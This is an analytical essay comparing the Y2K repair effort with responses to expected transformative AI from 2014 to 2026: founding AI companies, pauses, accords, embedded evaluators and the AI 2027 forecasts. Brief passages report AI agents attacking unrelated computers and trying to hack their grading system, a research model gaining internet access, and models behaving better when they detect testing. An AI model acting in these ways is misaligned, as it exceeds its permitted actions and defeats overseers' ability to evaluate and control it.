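Engineers and managers repaired computers, governments coordinated the work and changed the rules on lawsuits, and some households stored food or moved to the countryside. These responses should be judged separately, because a test showing that a bank's accounts would go wrong was not evidence that civilisation would collapse.

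### The fault and its repair

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored 1968 as 68. They expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000, as the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

Suppose a pension office wants to know how old a woman born in 1935 will be this year. Its computer subtracts one two-digit year from another:

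- In 1999: 99 − 35 = 64
- In 2000: 00 − 35 = −35

A woman born in 1935 should start drawing her pension when she turns 65 in 2000, but a program that stores only the last two digits of each year subtracts 35 from 00 and gives her age as −35. The program might crash, which would at least be easy to notice, or it might reject her claim or drop the minus sign and treat her as 35.

Some programs would fail before 2000 because they handled future dates. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working for a bank in 1986 when his boss saw that its new accounting software would break in stages. 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The bank's leaders refused to reconsider, the boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

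The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. This fix was permanent, but programmers had to change every stored date and every program that used them. LeadDev describes an insurance company with 30 million lines of code and more than 200,000 operations involving dates.

A quicker repair, called windowing, left the two-digit dates alone and added a rule for choosing the century. With a cut-off of 20, for example, a program reads 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, and 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. The pension calculation then becomes 2000 − 1935 = 65. But a window covers only a hundred years. This one would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015 and, from 1 January 2020, the current year as 1920. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) also describes a variant that used a 28-year shift. The days of the week repeat every 28 years, so a computer could treat 2000 as 1972 and still give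 the correct day of the week.

*Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999) reported officials' warnings that windowing was only a stopgap. Scoop's *The millennium bug is back with a vengeance*, citing New Scientist, says that as many as 80% of the quick fixes used windowing, and blames it for failures in parking meters, cash registers and a wrestling game in January 2020. New York's meters stopped taking card payments, though Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) notes that traffic officers kept writing tickets. Windowing was a sensible choice for a system that its owner really was about to replace, but the programmers of the 1960s had also assumed that their systems would soon be replaced.

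Changing the code was often the smaller part of the job. Many organisations had no list of the computers they owned, and few knew which of the chips built into lifts, pipelines and power stations kept track of the date. Young (2000), who managed two Y2K projects, says in *Reflection on Y2K* that testing took 50 to 80% of the effort.

### Forecasts and spending

In March 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni was warning of a recession (Yardeni 1998, *Year 2000 Recession?*). Three months later Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee on the problem, said he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a devastating worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). In July Anderson gave his university rough odds, which he thought typical of engineers working on the problem: 5% for serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48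 hours; 15% for lesser disruption, such as local utility failures; 60% for indirect damage from business failures abroad; and 20% for no measurable damage.

People feared that power and water would fail mainly because of the built-in chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of these chips would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), so the projection was at least 2,000 times too high. By November, John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on the problem, expected American power, telephone and financial networks to keep working, as he told Congress in *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

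The public heard more about the danger than about the improvement. Anderson found that journalists gave enormous coverage to his warnings in 1997 and 1998 but thought his later reassurance boring.

There was no agreed way to count the cost. In January 1999, *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* in The Christian Science Monitor reported worldwide forecasts from $150 billion to more than $1 trillion, and later estimates still varied widely. Most of the estimates below come from the Senate committee, which drew on government departments and two research firms, Gartner Group and International Data Corporation. The figure for businesses worldwide comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which was set up under the United Nations with World Bank money.

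| Source of estimate | Spending covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Businesses worldwide | $200 billion |
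| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Gartner's upper figure for the United States is higher than the centre's figure for every business in the world. The total is hard to estimate, partly because it is unclear whether to count a new computer that a company would have bought a year later anyway. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, says that most organisations spent less than 1% of their operating revenue.

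### What went wrong in January 2000

The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems, none of which caused serious disruption. Its list and the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) include these:

- An American spy-satellite system was out of action for hours.
- A Swedish-made kidney dialysis machine stopped disinfecting itself properly, which could have spread infection between patients. Staff in Scotland noticed, the centre alerted other countries, and nobody reported an injury.
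- All 18 of the Hong Kong police's breath-testing instruments stopped giving results.
- Some small American shops charged customers' credit cards twice, because the shops had not installed a free upgrade.
- A fault in a bank transfer delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day.
- Court computers failed in Naples and Venice.
- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

According to Umpleby, managers of Year 2000 programmes heard at a conference later that month that 80% of the failures had been insignificant, 16% had briefly interrupted a service and 4% had interrupted one significantly. News accounts sometimes made the failures sound worse. Goodwin (2000) wrote in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that safety systems had failed at ten nuclear power stations. In the official lists, the American faults are outside the safety systems and the Spanish ones are described as non-critical.

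Some of the worst harm came from an unnoticed fault in a hospital computer in Sheffield, England. The computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages until May 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

The repairs caused trouble too. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during testing on 29 December. Changes to a billing system in Manatee County, Florida, delayed 20,000 customers' corrected utility bills by a month. In Milwaukee, a telephone company had to reprint part of its directory because software it had updated for 2000 filled the government listings with errors.

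### The case for fix on failure

Because of the preparedness paradox, the quiet January did not settle whether the repairs had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most were not, and he had said so in newspaper columns during 1999, so this was not hindsight. In Quiggin (2005), *The Y2K scare*, he argues that organisations should have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously, and otherwise chosen "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to break before repairing it. He gives several reasons:

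- Computers have always had faults, and offices know how to work around them. Every leap year had presumably produced wrong dates, none of them serious enough to make the news.
- A built-in chip could hardly depend on the date for anything vital, because changing its battery would reset the clock and stop the machine.
- Dates matter most in accounting, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Failures would therefore arrive gradually and not all at midnight.
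- Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero.
- Italy, small firms and schools did much less than large English-speaking organisations and had little trouble.

The estimate of zero is too confident. Even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, occurring at random, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none, and an expected three in 1999 would imply about six in 2000. The accounting systems that had to handle the year 2000 early were also different from the power-station controls that would not have to until midnight on December 31. But the lack of critical failures in 1999 was good evidence that there would be few in 2000, and most governments paid too little attention to it.

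Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money, but would take all the blame, possibly in court, if anything broke. One who checked everything could always say that the checking had worked. He thinks this also explains why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits.

Anderson's survey of Cambridge University gives him independent support. The university's 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges, which included medical laboratories, kitchens and an aerial photography unit, checked their equipment in 1998 and 1999. Anderson reported three weeks before the new year that none of the faults they found would have had serious effects if left until January. If an electronic lock failed, for instance, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. The survey is valuable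 because Anderson looked at particular machines before anyone knew the outcome. But manufacturers had already supplied patches for the university's most expensive equipment, so the survey does not show what would have happened if they had waited too.

### Did Italy, Russia and South Korea really do nothing?

Defenders of the repairs have several replies to the comparison with countries that did less, and the replies suit some countries better than others.

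Italy did more to prepare than it seemed to. Critics often said that its government had spent only £1.6 million, but according to Goodwin that was the cost of running the coordination office, and government departments and businesses had spent billions. When Italy's coordinator began calling the main utilities in 1999, they told him the problem was already fixed, because multinational companies had been working with them without informing the government. Quiggin's evidence of Italian neglect includes an estimate that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was, but public awareness is a poor measure of what engineers had done.

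Russia spent far less, but it also had less to repair, and its power-station staff could run much of the equipment by hand. In *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K*, McConnell (2000), the director of the international centre, explained that most countries used digital computers to provide information to managers, not to control the electricity supply. Many organisations abroad also turned their clocks back, which postponed the real repair.

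South Korea is a harder case for the defenders, since it was industrialised and had plenty of computers. The Conversation includes it among the countries that critics say did little, and Anderson had noticed Korean companies doing nothing about equipment similar to what British companies were each spending over £100 million on. Yet the Korean failures on the official lists are minor. An apartment building lost heat and hot water, an aluminium plant had problems, and a university dated its graduation certificates 1900.

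Some of the countries that waited benefited from the work of those that didn't. The Conversation argues that software patches reached everyone, including people who had prepared nothing. Umpleby adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power and water networks, so a few companies' findings were useful everywhere. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says better tools cut the cost of repairing a line of business code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few pennies. Quiggin asks why, given these benefits, Australia didn't wait too. That is a fair question for Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody would have found out which equipment was safe.

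Some countries also had more failures than they admitted. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many. Senator Bennett put this down to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But these hidden failures also partly support Quiggin's argument, because waiting for a fault to appear was a reasonable plan if a company could fix it before its customers noticed.

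Countries probably did not spend roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers, though the international centre also tried to show that they had. Even after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country, the centre's own index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Late starters paid lower prices and some countries hid their costs better, but these factors seem unlikely to account for such a large gap.

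### The last dollar and the first

Both sides could be right. Suppose a company has 100 computer systems that will all fail unless repaired. Five are critical, and each costs $1 million to repair but would do $10 million of damage if it failed. The other 95 are minor, and each costs $100,000 to check and repair but would do only $20,000 of damage.

| Choice | Cost of repairs | Damage avoided | Net gain |
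|---|---|---|---|
| Repair nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Repair the five critical systems | $5 million | $50 million | $45 million |
| Repair everything | $14.5 million | $51.9 million | $37.4 million |

A company that repairs everything is far better off than if it had done nothing, even though about two-thirds of its money goes on repairs that cost more than they save. A rival that repairs only its critical systems spends a third as much and has a few annoying failures. An outsider comparing the two would be right that the extra repairs wasted money, but could not tell whether the critical repairs did, because both companies made them.

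The real comparison between countries has the same limit. No country that relied heavily on computers left all of them unrepaired, so nobody saw what would have happened without repairs. The evidence for spending the first dollar comes from tests and from the people who ran the systems. A manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, told Goodwin that its tills and crucial parts of its supply chain "would have stopped dead". He had a large budget to defend, but his staff could test the claim. In the comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, a software engineer recalled finding faults in systems used by pathology laboratories that served millions of patients. Quiggin had been on the board of an organisation that mostly published reports and was advised to check its microwave ovens, but he accepted that for programmers working on critical systems the bug was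 "a big deal" and the repairs a success.

Engineers and managers were therefore right to repair banking, payroll, retail and laboratory systems, but checking everything else was often wasteful. Silent errors like Sheffield's are a good reason to extend repairs a little beyond the systems that would obviously crash. Programmers had made a worse mistake earlier by using two-digit years long after memory had become cheap. Young found a system written in 1999 that still had the fault.

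No one knows how much money they wasted. Leon Kappelman, an information-systems professor who served on committees preparing for 2000, told Slate that 80 to 90% was well spent. The technology writer Robert Cringely, in Smith's *Y2K*, guessed that about half was wasted but thought the work worth doing even at double the price. Quiggin would say that most of it was wasted. None of them had the data to settle the question, and no government carried out a serious study of costs and benefits afterwards.

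### Side benefits

Many organisations say the work left them better run. For the first time they had complete lists of their equipment, written descriptions of their software, and tested backup plans. The US Postal Service rebuilt its computer systems. An Irish banking official told Smith that the changeover to the euro went so smoothly because of procedures developed for 2000.

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the programmes, and hardly any of it compares their organisations with ones that did less. The lists of computer systems are the most believable benefit, because several sources describe them and the need was obvious. The Defense Department, for example, had not known how many critical systems it had. New computers are a smaller gain than they appear, since the Commerce Department thought companies would have bought some of them later anyway. An analyst at Gartner told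 Goodwin in January 2000 that he didn't see many organisations changing how they managed technology as a result.

Claims linking preparations for 2000 to the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 are weaker. Slate says some experts, whom it does not name, believe that systems built for 2000 helped keep New York's communications working. It also credits the bug with the unusual cooperation inside the American government in December 1999, which the 9/11 Commission later praised. But the Commission was writing about the response to terrorist plots timed for the millennium, so the bug deserves little of the credit.

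### The patching rush of 2026

Companies are again hurrying to repair huge numbers of software faults, now security flaws that AI has found. By mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, but attackers were exploiting only about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). As with the Year 2000 bug, most of the faults will probably never matter. But attackers can search for security flaws that owners have left unrepaired, which was not a danger with a fax machine that printed the wrong date in 2000. Fix on failure is a much worse plan when the failure is a break-in. Hurried patching can also cause problems, as it did for Milwaukee's telephone company. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported that the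 US director of national intelligence blamed the rush to patch for an outage at the National Security Agency. Owners have good reason to start with flaws that attackers are already using and to test patches before installing them widely, though testing also gives attackers more time.

### What governments did

Governments were most useful when they helped people share what they had learned. Companies feared being sued if they told others which products were faulty. In October 1998 Congress limited their liability for statements about the bug made in good faith, and in July 1999 a second law discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to settle problems out of court. The first law was sensible and had few drawbacks, but the second is harder to judge. Quiggin thinks fear of lawsuits drove much of the waste, but Young says some boards took the bug seriously only when directors learned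 they could be personally liable. By July 1999 most large companies had probably already committed their money.

Britain handled medical equipment badly. Its Medical Devices Agency refused to collect information on which models would fail, saying it could not verify the claims. Hundreds of hospitals therefore wrote to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive replies.

International coordination cost comparatively little. Richer countries gave just over $100 million in direct aid, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen estimated that half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended in June 1999, and nearly all had serious programmes by then.

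The United States and Russia also set up a shared command centre in Colorado and repaired the hotlines between the White House and the Kremlin to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Computers could not launch missiles by themselves, but a faulty warning system might lead one side to believe it was under attack. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 had already shown this danger, so the precaution made sense whatever the chance of a Year 2000 fault.

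Officials were much less successful at predicting trouble abroad. According to Internet Scout's summary, the Senate committee expected in its first report that the most serious effects would be international. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. American officials had considered evacuating their citizens from the countries most at risk. That autumn they noticed that multinational companies in those countries seemed unworried. When they asked why, they learned that the companies had been working with the local utilities. They dropped the idea, though they let embassy staff leave Russia and Ukraine. Asking the companies a year earlier would have been better, but changing the plan on new evidence avoided a lot of needless disruption.

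Governments also pushed small businesses to act, which was probably a mistake. Britain set aside £70 million for a training programme aimed at small and medium-sized firms. Anderson concluded from his survey that the average small business owner was behaving quite rationally by doing nothing.

### Households and survivalists

Some families bought food, water, generators and firearms, or withdrew large sums of cash, according to the encyclopedia article *Year 2000 problem*. American food and drug sales were well above normal at the end of 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center knew of at least one bank that ran out of cash and closed for a day, but there was no general panic.

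A few weeks' supply of tinned food and bottled water was a robust choice because the family could eat the food later, and the supplies would have been useful in an ordinary storm. Stockpiling becomes harmful when many people stockpile something scarce at once. One British medical practice, worried about patients who could die without their drugs, began raising most of their prescriptions from 30 days' supply to 90. Anderson pointed out that if every practice had done this, the country would quickly have run short even if no computer failed.

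A smaller number of people expected "The End Of The World As We Know It", or TEOTWAWKI. The best known was Gary North, a fundamentalist Christian writer who ran a website about the bug. Some welcomed the collapse because they believed a better and simpler society would follow. They resembled earlier religious groups that had set dates for the end, except that engineers could test much of what they feared. By late 1999 tests had largely ruled out the idea that built-in chips would shut down the power and water, and people who still expected the end had to ignore the results. Even in January, according to Quiggin, a few suggested that the collapse had happened and that someone was hiding it. Goodwin reports that disappointed fanatics sent computer experts death threats.

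Nobody seems to have counted the people who moved to the countryside because of the bug. Anyone who gave up a job or sold a home to do so made a poor choice, given the evidence available. In mid-1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption at 5%, by which he meant long power cuts or a banking failure, not the permanent end of modern life.

In 1996 Anderson himself bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the possibility of chaos, but he kept his job in Cambridge. He planned to be at the house for the millennium, although by December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

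## What people convinced that AI is decisive have done, 2014 to 2026

Karnofsky ended his 2021 series on the most important century by telling convinced readers not to rush. In *Call to Vigilance* he advised them to take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise to put themselves "in a better position to take important actions when the time comes". That meant learning about AI and national security, moving towards relevant jobs, and getting to know others who shared their concern. He thought it was often unclear whether larger actions would help or do harm.

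Following this advice required little sacrifice and was easy to reverse, so it made sense even for someone who half believed him. It also suited his forecast, which left plenty of time. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Other people who shared the belief had already founded companies to build AI themselves. In 2025 Karnofsky joined one of them, Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

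### Founding companies so that careful people would lead

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would own the technology on the world's behalf and staff would receive startup-style pay. By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI later published. OpenAI opened that December.

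Altman reasoned much like the physicists who raced Germany to the atomic bomb. Unlike Germany, Google really was trying to build the technology, and it published much of what it learned. OpenAI's board was a weaker safeguard than it looked. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said Altman and Dario Amodei also disliked each other. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore began partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead, and both became competitors themselves.

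Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds large models. It argues that some dangers may appear only in AI systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. Anthropic concluded that safety research needed an organisation able to build them, and accepted that this might speed up the technology it feared. It also conceded that almost everyone who has called their own work one of the biggest developments in history "has been wrong, often laughably so".

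Amodei also argues for a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly and still succeeds can push its rivals to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

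### Did they speed up the race?

Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned in 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the company made the world better. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier (the most advanced models) without moving it forward. Eventually it came to favour pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build its own successors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then pushed it forward without clearly admitting a change of policy.

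Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also noticed that Anthropic has an incentive not to view its rivals more charitably, because it justifies its speed by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, and its work would be harder to defend if they could. The company has also dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

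In October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the most substantial of these. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, after building stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He accepted that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but thought Anthropic's record supported the strategy as a whole.

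Anthropic probably sped up the commercial AI race, though nobody can say by how much. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, but the race took off anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so one careful company could not prevent it by holding back. By September 2026, however, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, and a competitor that successful is unlikely to have left everyone else's pace unchanged.

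No one can yet judge whether the gains in safety were worth it, because that depends on how dangerous the next generations of AI turn out to be and on what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic. One part of the strategy may become testable soon. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets it as racing to the most capable AI that the company thinks it can control, then using its lead to make that AI safe. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month when Anthropic reaches that point. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos.

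Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and posts online as So8res, is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would build it more safely than others. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. This standard is demanding but fair, because the founders' main excuse is that they can't stop the race alone.

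Changing course may also have become harder since November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and its market value passed $1 trillion. A public company has many other reasons to continue, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project did. Anthropic's prospectus did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Statements, treaties and pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, but no leading laboratory did. That May, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, signed the statement, which did not commit them to any action.

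In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The following month, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used to train AI and tracked the necessary chips.

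The draft resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, with chips in place of uranium. The main difference is that private companies own today's technology, and several of their leaders say they want limits on it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares studying the dangers of the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right that safety researchers have learned more from later models. But governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect AI companies and when rivals may lawfully agree to slow down, questions they still had not settled three years later.

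Amodei changed his mind about slowing down in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading their work. That incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an understanding with China. Altman and Musk quickly agreed that AI should slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

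Competition law makes a joint slowdown difficult, because rival companies normally may not agree to hold back their products. A company that slows down alone avoids the legal problem but lets its rivals catch up. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow exemption covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but it would probably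 not protect an agreement to delay new models.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes its terms less favorably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems about right so far, although outside auditors could make it harder for a careless company to hide problems. The companies have until 31 December to hire them (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

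Companies have also paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some training in August 2026. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

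These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, which many people had doubted, but they have slowed AI very little. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025. Even if the company stopped all its research for six weeks every year, it would still progress about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). The actual delay covered only one stage of training, so it presumably slowed progress less than that.

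Public statements had little visible effect on the companies for three years, but the events of 2026 led them to act within weeks. Similarly, the Cuban missile crisis had a greater effect on Kennedy and Khrushchev than a decade of petitions. The statements may have prepared people to take the events of 2026 seriously, but nobody can measure that.

### Outside evaluators and alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they don't. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that making AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or impossible. It wanted its research to show which was true, because if safety was impossible, the right response would be to warn people and stop dangerous development. This is a good reason to do the research, but the research helps only if the company decides in advance what evidence would make it stop.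 Anthropic made that less clear when it dropped its pledge to halt.

The closest parallel to people who test AI is the engineers who set computers' clocks forward before 2000 to look for date faults. The main difference is that an AI model, unlike a date fault, may detect that it is being tested and behave better. This is one reason evaluators want to examine a company's training methods as well as its finished models.

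In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). This fits Amodei's account of rivals copying good practices, though the White House accord was also pushing companies in the same direction.

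METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is the most useful result of this access so far. The estimate embarrassed the company, as the title of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) suggests, and Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing it. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

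### AI 2027 and its changing dates

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now a former OpenAI researcher, described what he expected from AI over the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right. His mistakes included expecting American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and predicting a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

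*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a much more dramatic scenario, in which AI takes over the work of programming AI and, during 2027, becomes superintelligent, far beyond any human ability. In one ending, developers slow down and things go reasonably well, while in the other they keep racing and the AI kills everyone by mid-2030. The title misled many readers, because 2027 was only the year the authors considered most likely for human-level AI. Their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

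In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped write. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. They had predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI's value to reach $500 billion in June, but it did so in October. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario.

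In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication (21/0.65), around December 2027.

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Most of the dates below are for an automated coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. The last row is for a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over the best human research team in the world.

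| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 (superhuman researcher) | 2027 | 2027 |

When the forecast dates moved later, newspapers reported it as a retreat, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier again. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

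The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

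Lifland and colleagues' reasoning depends heavily on METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. They took this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put the AI effect between about 1.2 and 2.4. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect as large as 1.7 by November.

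A surprise that large is a good reason to doubt the old model and to check the new number before relying on it, particularly since that number comes from a single company. Lifland's date moved by more than two years in three months, and for a harder milestone, which suggests that neither his August nor his November forecast deserves much confidence. In August he at least acknowledged the uncertainty, giving a one-in-ten chance that an automated coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

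Still, the authors gave numbers, graded themselves and explained each change, so their claims, unlike Hiram Edson's, can be proved wrong. By December 2026 the scenario had been roughly right about the direction of progress, but its dates were usually somewhat early. Its most important claims concern 2027 and later, so nobody can judge them yet.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

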